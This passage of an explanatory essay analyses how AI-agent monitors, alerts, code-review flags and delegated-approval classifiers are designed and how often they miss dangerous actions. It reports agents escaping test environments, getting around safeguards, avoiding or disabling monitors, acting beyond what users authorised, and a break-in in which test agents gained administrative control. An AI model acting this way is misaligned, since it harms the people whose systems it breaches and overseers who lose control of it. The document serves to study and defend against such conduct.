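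An invented example shows how filtering flags in stages can save people's time. Suppose 100 of a million runs are bad. The first stage flags 98 of these and 5% of the harmless runs, which produces about 50,000 false alarms. If the second stage dismisses 98% of those false alarms and the third dismisses 95% of the rest, only about 50 reach a person. If each of the later stages also wrongly dismisses 5% of the bad runs it receives, people get about 88 true flags and 50 false ones, a precision of 64%.

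The later stages reduce the amount of human review needed, but they also discard about 10 bad runs that the first stage had caught, and nobody sees those runs. The later stages may also make the same mistakes as each other, since a convincing excuse in the agent's written reasoning could mislead all of them. A laboratory could check for both problems by having people review a small random sample of the runs that each stage dismissed.

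### Deadlines and defaults

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They then have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the flag is a false positive, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

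In June, on-call staff considered whether they needed to stop the test. Under the new rule, if the alert had received the highest severity, they would have had to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was false. They could not have shown this, because agents really were misusing an internal service. It is uncertain whether the alert would have received the highest severity, since it came from a conventional security tool and OpenAI's paging rule is for its chain-of-thought monitors. OpenAI is writing a protocol that will set severity levels for other security signals and for misbehaviour that employees notice themselves.

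Suppose pausing a run for a few hours costs $20,000 and a serious break-in costs $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if it has more than a 0.2% chance of preventing a break-in. After half an hour of inconclusive investigation, few responders could honestly put the chance of serious harm as low as 0.2%. But pausing after every minor alert would stop a great deal of harmless work, and researchers would soon press for exceptions. The rule is practical because it applies only to the most severe alerts, so the severity rating is very important.

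A rule for uncertain responders doesn't help when nobody answers an alert. In August 2026, OpenAI was still building a system that would automatically end a test if the people it paged did not respond quickly. Without such a system, even an accurate alert has no effect if nobody reads it.

Suppose staff receive 1,000 alerts, 100 of them about dangerous runs, and fail to answer a tenth of each kind in time. If unanswered runs continue by default, 10 dangerous runs carry on, whereas stopping them by default ends those 10 along with 90 harmless ones. At $20,000 each, the 100 stops cost $2 million, which is worthwhile if at least 2% of the unanswered dangerous runs would otherwise have led to a $10 million break-in.

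The default also affects how people behave. If unanswered pages stop an experiment, researchers who want it to continue have a reason to make sure someone answers, which they lack if the experiment continues anyway. But people who expect the software to stop dangerous runs may feel less need to hurry, and they may dismiss a flag too quickly in order to save an experiment. OpenAI's requirement that they be certain should discourage hasty dismissals, but a laboratory would have to check some dismissals afterwards to know whether it does.

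By November, OpenAI could stop some activity without waiting for a decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out its safeguards from training to public release, and the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises them. Training takes place without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. This is a sensible trigger for an automatic stop because software can usually establish whether a model has contacted an outside computer, whereas judging whether an agent means to deceive someone takes interpretation.

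OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a person giving the order, but if the alert and the responders each take their full 30 minutes, an hour passes before anyone gives it. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrative control across several systems, so a response within an hour would have interrupted them. The same response would be too slow to stop an agent from publishing a password or deleting a database, which takes seconds, so a laboratory has to prevent such actions rather than rely on flags about them.

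An automatic stop should also apply when the monitor fails. If an agent has disabled the monitor, or the monitor has crashed or refused to read a log, no page will go out and no deadline will start. The simplest protection is for the monitor to send a regular signal that it is working, and for the software to pause the agents when the signal stops.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

Laboratories also have to investigate what their agents have already done. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a September article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included escaping test environments, getting around safeguards and trying to avoid monitors. At half an hour each, even 20,000 incidents would take 10,000 hours to investigate,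 or about a year's work for five people.

The total comes from unnamed sources and combines very different events, including unsuccessful attempts and incidents from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but Anthropic had made the task impossible to solve without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts, so companies that test their models heavily will accumulate many incidents even if misbehaviour is uncommon.

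Reviewers could prioritize alerts from tests by whether the agent affected anything outside the test. An attempt that the test was designed to provoke, and that stayed inside it, can wait. Setting aside every alert from a test would also shorten the queue, but it would be risky. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, and the June responders knew that.

Some incidents take far more than half an hour to investigate. For its investigation of the break-in, METR had about 1,300 agent transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and around 1.2 million file fragments from the message board. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read. METR therefore delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which cost about $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, ignoring the file fragments.

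METR warned that these agents were often unreliable and may have made errors that its staff did not catch. Hall and Thompson quote METR's observation that GPT-5.6 Sol would "often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. An agent that has done something forbidden may have written a plausible justification for it, and an AI investigator that accepts the justification could close a case that a person would have pursued.

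## Writing, ranking and placing flags so that they are read

METR's investigators had to work through transcripts that weren't written for them. People who design a monitor or an AI reviewer have more control over its flags, because they can decide which findings reach a person, in what order, in what words and at what point in the work.

### Which findings to show

OpenAI designed its code reviewer to be reliable first and thorough second. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the changed lines and a default prompt, it made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms. Comments from the model they trained for reviewing were less likely to be wrong or unimportant. More than 80% of developers' reactions to the deployed reviewer's comments are positive, though the developers who react may not be typical.

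But safety also needs recall, and a reviewer that withholds its doubtful findings will sometimes fail to report a disastrous problem. Developers seem to share this concern. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, more of them complained about missed issues than about too many comments, and they rated running several passes or several agents on one change among the most helpful ways to improve AI review.

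OpenAI partly addresses the problem by keeping the deployed reviewer separate from the over-sensitive checks it uses in training. Those checks have extra information about the task, whereas the deployed reviewer often has to infer what a developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single system could fail at both jobs. For example, a coding model trained too heavily to pass its checker's review may develop an overcautious or stilted style that frustrates users.

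A deployed reviewer can show people only a few of its doubtful findings without discarding the rest, which can go to a second AI check or into a log that people sample. Suppose a reviewer produces 100 findings. It is confident about 20, of which 18 are right, and unsure about 80, of which 8 are right. A second AI check then confirms 5 of those 8 and 2 of the 72 false ones.

| What the reader sees | Flags | Real problems | Precision | Checking time at 10 minutes each |
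|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 26 | 26% | 16.7 hours |
| Confident findings only | 20 | 18 | 90% | 3.3 hours |
| Confident findings and those the second check confirmed | 27 | 23 | 85% | 4.5 hours |

With these invented figures, the second check recovers most of what the strict policy would have hidden and takes a person little more than an hour. An experiment at OpenAI by Trębacz and colleagues suggests that using computing power this way is useful. They varied how much computing their reviewer could use on problems that people had already confirmed. Even a small amount of computing found a large share of the serious problems, and more computing mostly improved the reviewer's calibration and reduced false alarms. The test can't show whether more computing also reveals problems that nobody has noticed.

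The 73 remaining findings, 3 of them real, go into the log. If the log collects 2,000 findings in a month and a person who reads a random 100 finds 4 real problems, the whole log probably contains about 80. This estimate is rough, and the sample is also consistent with 20 or 200, but it is enough to detect a policy that hides far too much. A log can't prevent harm by itself, and by the break-even formula, a doubtful finding about a severe harm can still be worth showing.

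### Order and caps

Readers often stop before the end of a list, so the order of flags matters. Anthropic's code reviewer ranks its findings by severity, posts one overview comment and attaches a separate comment to each faulty line. It reports findings on only 31% of changes with fewer than 50 lines, so ranking matters mainly for large changes.

Reviewers should sort flags for ordinary bugs by the expected time saved per minute of checking rather than by severity, because some flags take much longer to check than others. Suppose a reviewer has 30 minutes. One flag describes a bug that would waste 120 minutes, has a 90% chance of being right and takes the full 30 minutes to check. Six others describe bugs that would waste 40 minutes each, have an 80% chance of being right and take 5 minutes each to check. Checking the severe flag saves 108 minutes on average, while checking the other six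 saves 192. It is safer to put a possible leak of customer data first, because nobody can estimate well how much checking it would save.

Either order depends on ratings that distinguish one finding from another. Sorting by severity would have done little to help curl's maintainers, for example, because Anthropic's scanner rated 44 of its 45 findings as low.

A cap on the number of comments is simpler and works even if the ratings are poor. The harm it does depends on which comments it hides. Anthropic's sample limit of five applies only to minor comments, so a reader misses little. If it applied to all comments, it would often hide something important in a change of over 1,000 lines, where the reviewer averages 7.5 findings.

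One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed avoided both the long list and the cap by having the tool present comments one at a time. "I cannot tolerate having to scroll back through 15 different things," the developer said. This makes each decision easier, but someone who stops after the fourth comment never sees the fifth, so the tool still has to order them sensibly.

### Interrupting people in proportion to the danger

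A flag can block the work, interrupt it or stay in the background until somebody looks. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* proposes that more critical alerts should interrupt more, and that designers should also weigh the importance of the work they interrupt. Hospitals have tried parts of this idea for two decades, and their results are the best available evidence for designing AI flags.

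*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to detect dangerous combinations of drugs. One displayed alerts differently according to their severity, and the other did not. Across 71,350 alerts, prescribers complied with 29% at the first hospital and 10% at the second.

Prescribers complied with 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiered software and 34% at the other, but the tiered software used a "hard stop" that prevented them from overriding these alerts, so the 100% figure doesn't show that they paid more attention. The moderately severe alerts are more informative because prescribers could override them, and compliance was still higher with the tiered software, at 29% against 10%. The study compared only two hospitals, so other differences between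 them could explain some of the gap.

A randomised trial by Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, gives stronger evidence about interruption. It tested two alerts in neurology clinics in Tennessee. When a patient checked in, a statistical model estimated the patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. If the risk was at least 2%, the software randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up window or a small icon in the patient's summary. Pointing at the icon opened the same window.

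| | Pop-up | Icon only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess the patient's risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The difference is very large, but part of it may come from how the trial counted decisions. It counted a decision only if the clinician used the alert, so it would have missed assessments made without touching the icon. A year earlier, before either alert existed, clinicians in the same clinics documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits, and adding an icon probably didn't halve that rate. Only about half of the decisions made in the pop-up led to a documented assessment, compared with 11 of the 12 made through the icon. Some clinicians may have clicked "assess" in the pop-up just to close it.

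The trial also tested interruption under very favourable conditions, because the pop-ups were rare. About 71 clinicians received 289 of them over six months, or roughly four each. The result supports interrupting people for rare and serious flags, but it can't show how they would respond to four interruptions an hour.

If interruptions work best when they are rare, removing the least important ones should make the rest more effective. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a Baltimore hospital that tried this by switching off its "intermediate" drug interaction alerts and keeping the "severe" ones. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of alerts that clinicians accepted rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

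For orders that triggered a single alert, acceptance can be measured separately for each type of alert. Acceptance of drug interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but as with the pharmacists' alerts, removing the ones that clinicians dismissed most often could have raised the average by itself. If the quieter system had made clinicians more attentive, acceptance of the other alerts should also have risen. It stayed at 7.7% for duplicate drug alerts and fell from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergy alerts.

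The change still saved clinicians a lot of clicking. Over five months, they dismissed alerts on about 22,000 fewer orders and accepted one on about 370 fewer. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how often accepting an alert on those 370 orders would have prevented harm, which the study didn't measure. This suggests that cutting the lowest tier of AI flags reliably saves time but may not restore trust in the rest, especially if most of them are still wrong.

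An invented scheme for AI flags might use four tiers:

| Example | How the flag reaches a person |
|---|---|
| An agent is about to delete a company's customer database | The software blocks the action until a person decides |
| A code change lets any customer read other customers' orders | The author has to answer before merging the change |
| A report crashes when a month has no sales | A comment appears on the faulty line |
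| A variable has an unclear name | The overview includes it in a count |

Every team that adds a kind of flag will be tempted to put it in the highest tier. A company could prevent this by setting a limit for each tier, such as one blocked action per developer per month, so that a team has to move one kind of flag to a lower tier before it can raise another.

### What a flag should contain

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 53% of developers found AI comments too wordy or complex at least half the time, and 42% found them nitpicking that often. Sun and colleagues studied AI review tools on GitHub and found that developers acted more often on concise comments and on comments that included code.

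Shorter comments let readers spot mistakes sooner, but they don't make a poor AI reviewer more accurate. About a quarter of the developers in the survey had told their AI reviewer to change the length, tone or format of its comments, or had seen others do so, but hardly anyone ranked this as the most helpful strategy. They rated several passes and project-specific instructions much higher.

People can act on a short message very quickly. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, clinicians treating sinus infections took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge a pop-up, enough time to read about 30 words at an ordinary speed. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. The hospital had first run the alert silently, recording when it would have appeared, which gave the researchers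 a comparison group. A company could also run a new kind of AI flag silently to learn how many flags it would produce before anyone has to read them.

A useful flag makes one claim, gives its exact location, explains the consequence and includes evidence that the reader can check quickly. Take an invented comment on a function that deletes the accounts of people who haven't logged in for two years:

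> Great work on this refactor! The structure is clean and the new function is well named. I noticed a few things that may be worth considering. The function `purge_inactive` relies on `last_login`, and date handling is a common source of subtle errors in applications of this kind. If `last_login` is empty, the conversion helper returns a default value, which could potentially lead to unexpected behaviour in certain edge cases, including data integrity issues. It might also help to document the two-year limit, move it into a named constant and consider whether time zones are handled consistently. You may want to add more tests to improve coverage. One option would be a dedicated date service that validates all incoming values, which would also make future changes easier. Overall this looks good, but please review the points above carefully before merging.

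The reviewer has found a serious bug here, and most readers would miss it. A better version would be:

> `accounts.py`, line 48: the nightly clean-up deletes new users. An account with no login yet gets the default date 1 January 1970, which is past the two-year limit. A test that creates an account, runs `purge_inactive` and then looks the account up fails because the account has been deleted.

| In the long flag | In the short flag |
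|---|---|
| Praise and a closing reminder | Cut |
| A general remark about dates | Cut |
| "Unexpected behaviour in certain edge cases" | "Deletes new users" |
| Documentation, the named constant and time zones | Moved to the log or to separate flags |
| "Add more tests" | One test that fails |
| A proposal for a new date service | Cut, since the fix needs only a line or two |

The rewrite reduces about 140 words to 42, which saves less than half a minute of reading. It saves far more time on checking, because a reader of the long version has to work out which value the helper returns and what then happens to the account. If the rewrite cuts checking from ten minutes to two per flag, a developer with two hours a week for AI flags can check 60 instead of 12.

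The consequence of a fault deserves the most prominent place in a flag because a small change can look harmless. Anthropic describes a one-line change to one of its own services that would have stopped people from logging in. The fault was easy to miss in the code but obvious once the AI reviewer pointed it out, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

Cutting the long comment also removes its concern about time zones, which could turn out to be justified. That concern should get its own flag if the reviewer can show that something goes wrong, and otherwise belongs in the log. The short version also drops words such as "might" and "potentially". Hedges are useful when they separate guesses from confirmed findings, but not when the reviewer attaches them to everything. A plain note such as "confirmed by running the code" or "from reading only, not run" is clearer.

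A failing test doesn't prove that the code is wrong either, because an AI reviewer that misunderstands the program's purpose can write a test that correct code will fail. The reader still has to judge whether the test describes what the program should do. This takes seconds in the example, since no company wants its new customers deleted.

### When and where flags appear

The best-known evidence about timing comes from Infer, a program that Facebook used to find bugs in its apps. Infer analyses code with fixed rules and does not use a language model. At first, it ran overnight on a whole codebase, and engineers assigned its findings to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. Those developers fixed almost none. When Facebook then had Infer comment on each change during code review, developers fixed over 70% of its findings, according to Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues in *Scaling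 Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019).

Developers who get a flag during review still remember the code and have it open, and the software doesn't have to work out who should receive the flag. But the comparison probably overstates the effect of timing, because the overnight scans covered old code that had been running without obvious trouble. Developers had less reason to fix bugs there than in code they were about to release.

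A similar rule of thumb in medicine is that a drug warning should ideally appear when the doctor first enters the drug, according to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*. The Baltimore hospital's software showed warnings only when the doctor signed all the orders together, by which time the work was nearly finished.

Many companies now run AI reviewers even earlier than Facebook ran Infer. Engineers at OpenAI can start a review from the command line before they share their code, and Trębacz and colleagues report that this often catches problems before a pull request exists. In Newman and colleagues' survey, the strategy that developers rated most helpful was to have the author or an AI tool review a change before anyone else does. Colleagues then don't have to read code that its author will soon rewrite, or pick through the AI's comments to find the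 change. One interviewee complained that agents comment on the entire file, "which makes it impossible to review".

The drawback is that an author who dismisses a flag in private leaves no record. An engineering manager in the study asks everyone to run the team's review agent before submitting a change, then asks an AI on the shared platform the same question to check whether they did. A company could instead attach the list of dismissed flags to the pull request and have a colleague look only at the severe ones.

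Early reviews also cost money. Anthropic's reviewer takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25, so running it after each of five revisions would cost around $100. A cheap check while the developer is working and one thorough review before the merge would cost less. The developer has probably started something else by the time a 20-minute review arrives, but they will remember the code far better than they would a month later.

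An old bug can be worth reporting when a developer is already working on the code around it, because that developer can fix it more easily than one who gets it in a list of hundreds. For example, while checking a change to the encryption code in TrueNAS, a storage system, Anthropic's reviewer found an existing fault nearby that erased stored encryption keys every time the system synchronised. But developers often reject suggestions that go beyond the purpose of a change, so the reviewer should flag faults outside the change only when they are serious.

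### Removing what readers find unhelpful

Google's Tricorder platform ran many separate code checks and showed the results during review, each with a "Not useful" button. If developers rejected more than about 10% of a check's results, Google could switch the check off until its author had improved it. In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) counted a result as an "effective false positive" if the developer chose not to act on it, even if it was technically correct.

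That policy suits a check that looks for one kind of problem, but a language model has no such separate checks to switch off. Google can partly get around this with its newer AI reviewer by withdrawing a best-practice document that leads to bad comments. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 25% of developers had used, or seen others use, feedback from human reviewers to improve their AI reviewer's instructions, and 11% reported scaling AI review back after complaints.

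A more ambitious method is a trained filter, such as the one Lin and colleagues built to hide CodeRabbit comments that developers would probably reject. Their best version reached an F1 score of 76%. F1 combines the precision P and recall R of the filter's predictions into one number:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The score sounds better than it is. A filter that hid every comment would have a recall of 100%. If developers rejected 56% of the comments, as in the full dataset, its precision would be 56% and its F1 score 72%. The trained filter is therefore only slightly better by this measure than having no AI reviewer at all. (The test used a sample of 297 comments, in which the share of rejections may have been somewhat different.)

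GPT-5.1, which had no such training, scored at most 24% because it predicted very few of the rejections. This isn't surprising, since the models had only the comment and, in some tests, the changed code. In about 43% of the false alarms in the dataset, CodeRabbit had misunderstood how the whole system was supposed to work, and a filter is unlikely to detect that from a few lines.

The ConceptRM filter of February 2026 addresses a different weakness, that a dismissal is a poor guide to whether a comment was bad. Yu and colleagues started with 74,876 comments from a large internet company, of which developers had accepted a third, rejected a third and ignored a third. Senior engineers judged a small set of comments to guide the voting models described earlier, which then relabelled the rest. With 100 of these judgements and a unanimous vote required, the models overturned about 70% of the rejections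 and labelled 84% of the ignored comments as good.

These are the models' verdicts, so they don't prove that developers were wrong 70% of the time. But the final filter did better on a separate test of 1,000 comments, half of which engineers had judged to be good:

| | No filter | Filter trained on raw dismissals | Filter trained on cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad comments hidden | 0 of 500 | 365 | 241 |
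| Good comments hidden | 0 of 500 | 174 | 65 |
| Comments the developer sees | 1,000 | 461 | 694 |
| Share of those that are good | 50% | 71% | 63% |

The cleaned filter in the table used 1,000 judgements by engineers instead of 100, and it hides far fewer good comments than the raw filter. But the raw filter would look better to a company that measures only what developers see, because its list is shorter and a larger share of the list is good. Those measurements would miss the 174 good comments that the raw filter hides. The cleaned filter still hides 13% of the good comments, which is too many for security flaws.

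A filter can also learn to hide flags that are true but unwelcome. Suppose a team dismisses 20 warnings about missing permission checks in an internal tool because only colleagues can reach it. The filter learns to hide such warnings. A year later, the company opens the tool to customers, and the filter hides another warning that now matters. The filter can't learn from this mistake because developers can't accept a warning they never see.

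Three precautions would help. The most severe tier should bypass the filter. The filter should treat a comment as a bad example only when a developer marked it as incorrect, not when the developer was busy or disagreed about priorities. The system should also show a small random share of the comments it would otherwise hide, perhaps one in twenty, so that developers can catch the filter's mistakes.

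Yu and colleagues had their engineers count a comment as bad if fixing the problem would take more effort than it was worth, but only if the problem posed no security or functional risk. Under this rule, a filter can hide comments that are true but trivial. Someone has to decide what counts as a risk, and it shouldn't be the people whose work the flags would delay.

### Testing readers with planted flags

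These measures affect what a person sees, but a company also needs to know whether the person still notices real problems. Airports test this with threat image projection. The software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and after the screener responds, a message reveals that it was a test. Screeners get immediate feedback, and the airport can measure how often they detect threats that would otherwise almost never appear.

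That rarity also makes it hard to establish whether the method helps people catch real weapons. The best support comes from a laboratory study, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), in which Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues had volunteers search for rare targets. Several attempts to reduce the misses failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit lasted into periods when targets were rare and feedback stopped. However, the practice made people more willing to report a target, so it would probably also lead to more false alarms.

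The earlier studies of mammograms and permission prompts used planted cases only to measure performance. Anthropic's permission-prompt study is a good model for AI agents because approving the planted command did no harm.

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 flags from an agent monitor each week, and 2 are true. Adding 10 flags a week about misbehaviour that researchers have staged raises the share of true flags from 1% to almost 6%. At ten minutes per flag, the additional checks take 100 minutes a week, or about 5% more of the reviewer's time. After ten weeks, the reviewer has checked 100 staged flags. If they recognised the misbehaviour in 80 of them, the detection rate is 80%, give or take 8 percentage points.

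For code review, a company should plant both correct and wrong flags. If developers follow 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, the company has directly measured their trust calibration. The software would have to reveal each test as soon as the developer responds, before a needless change reaches the shared code.

Planted flags can fail if readers learn to recognise them. Staged misbehaviour may be cruder than real misbehaviour, so a high detection rate in tests could give false confidence. Flags based on past incidents are more realistic, although experienced staff may remember them. Employees may resent secret tests, particularly if managers use the results to rank them. Telling everyone in advance that some flags are tests, without identifying which, would be fairer and would probably make people read more carefully.

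A company can also plant a problem earlier in the process by giving the monitor a staged transcript instead of putting a finished flag in the queue. This tests the monitor, filters, ranking and routing as well as the reader. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have run a drill that ended only when somebody with the authority to stop the test responded. It could have learned from the drill that its responders' findings weren't reaching people with that authority.

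## Letting an AI settle routine cases

Better flags make each decision easier, but people still have to make every one. Under delegated approval, an AI makes the routine decisions and leaves people only the ones it can't settle. The AI checks an agent's proposed action before it happens, allowing it if it seems harmless and blocking it if it seems dangerous. OpenAI's internal monitor, by contrast, reviews actions after they happen. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer delegated approval in their coding agents, where it replaces most permission prompts.

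### Anthropic's auto mode

In the version that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes, an action goes through up to three checks:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can do little lasting harm, such as reading files, editing files inside the project folder and running narrow kinds of command that the user has approved in advance.
2. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer on everything else. Its instructions are to block when in doubt.
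3. If the filter blocks an action, the same model considers it again and reasons step by step before deciding.

After a confirmed block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again.

Auto mode also suspends very broad permissions, such as a rule that lets the agent run any Python program. By June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed every command or was nearly as broad. For them, auto mode can add checks as well as remove prompts.

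Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

| | Fast filter alone | With the reasoning check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
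| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, the fast filter alone would wrongly block about 850, while the full system, which adds a reasoning check, would wrongly block about 40. But the full system has an 83% chance of stopping the dangerous action, compared with 93% for the filter alone. Over a million actions, adding the reasoning check would prevent about 81,000 false blocks and let about 10 more dangerous actions through.

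The limit of 20 blocks helps explain why Anthropic accepted this. False blocks would use up the limit after about 235 harmless actions with the fast filter alone, compared with about 5,000 with the reasoning check. Users who had to step in every 235 actions or so might well turn the checks off.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 9 of 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

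These figures are for an older version. The current documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, lists a newer model as the default classifier. Anthropic has also given the classifier more information about the project it protects. Such changes reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks internet access. It needs permission to do anything outside. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a system released in April that sends these requests to a second agent. That agent considers what the user wants, the security policy and the damage the action could do. An illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use shows what happens to 10,000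 actions:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stays inside the sandbox and needs no review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approves it | 713 |
| Auto-review denies it and Codex finds a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review denies it and Codex stops to ask the user | 3 |

Without Auto-review, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted somebody. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 7 denials were right. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier example, on average at most one of the denials was right.

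Real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so OpenAI measured recall on synthetic ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The 99.3% covers running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When OpenAI added deletions and tampering, recall fell to 90.2%, mainly because Auto-review allowed cases it rated too minor to block. It would have denied at least one action in 96.1% of the runs in MonitoringBench, a set of difficult runs. That standard is easier to meet than recall on single actions, because Auto-review gets several chances to deny an action in each run.

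OpenAI also tested Auto-review's convenience and found that it approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This rate is a poor measure of judgement, since an AI that perfectly copied careless users would score 100%. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### What the 89% result supports

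The most striking evidence for delegated approval comes from Anthropic's permission-prompt study, in which human testers refused only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did equally well early and late in a session. Anthropic also reports how often the classifier and the testers disagreed, which gives these counts:

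| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers as an extra check on the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. This is strong evidence for replacing habitual clicking. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the commands would still have run.

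The study can't show that the classifier beats careful review, because it had no group of careful reviewers. A reviewer who caught 95% of the commands would beat the classifier, but the study doesn't show whether people can do that when they try. It also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked commands it should have allowed, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

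Anthropic concedes this in its advice to users. In March, it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who already approves every action carefully. In August, it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones real customers depend on. These reviews take little time if such changes are rare. A team that makes five a day could spend 15 minutes on each and finish in 75 minutes.

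Anthropic's data from real use also favour auto mode. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, a model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But this comparison depends on how often the system flags each kind of session. If it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, about 6 flagged manual sessions and 7 flagged auto mode sessions would contain such harm. Users also chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for safer work.

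Independent tests of auto mode are less favourable than Anthropic's. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran agents on 682 tasks designed to lead them to cause harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval system. They used an OpenAI model as the classifier and ran the two conditions in different agent software, so the gap may differ for Anthropic's product. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions when the requests were deliberately ambiguous, a much harder workload than Anthropic's.

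### Hard cases without context

One objection to delegated approval dates from 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves people with an arbitrary collection of tasks that designers couldn't automate. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, repeats this concern in *TechDispatch #2/2025*, its September 2025 paper on human oversight.

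A user who answers every prompt from a coding agent at least has a chance to follow the work, but one who gets a request after three hours has to reconstruct what the agent was doing and why. Auto mode gives them little help, because its explanation for a block usually names only the rule that applied, such as "Data Exfiltration".

On the other hand, a person with fewer cases has more time for each. In an hour, someone can answer 720 prompts at 5 seconds each or 3 at 20 minutes each. Some of the remaining cases are also easy for a person. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. For example, it may have no record that a server belongs to the company, which an employee could confirm in seconds.

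Software can also give the approver more context. The same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, and an approver that reads only the command can't tell which it will do. Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs each command in a sealed environment and gives an AI approver a short report of what changed. If the approver objects, Caper restores the earlier state.

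Wu and colleagues tested the report on pairs of tasks with the same command, one harmful and one harmless. With the report, the approver blocked the command in 1.0% of harmless tasks, down from 61.8%. The share of harmful tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. In their larger set of tasks, a typical report was about 900 characters, or roughly 150 words, so a person could read one in under a minute. They didn't test whether the report would help people decide.

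The cases that never reach a person are a more serious problem. The EDPS warns against assuming that an automated system will hand over unusual cases, since it may not detect them. Auto mode normally calls in the user after repeated blocks, so nobody reviews a dangerous action that the classifier wrongly approves. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, which the user could have confirmed or denied immediately.

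Reviewing a random sample of approved actions would rarely uncover these mistakes. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of those, a reviewer would have to read about 59,000 actions to find one. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, but warns that the harm may already have happened by the time anyone reviews a sample. For irreversible actions, users of auto mode can write "ask" rules, which force a prompt for chosen commands whatever the classifier would have decided.

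### Loss of practice

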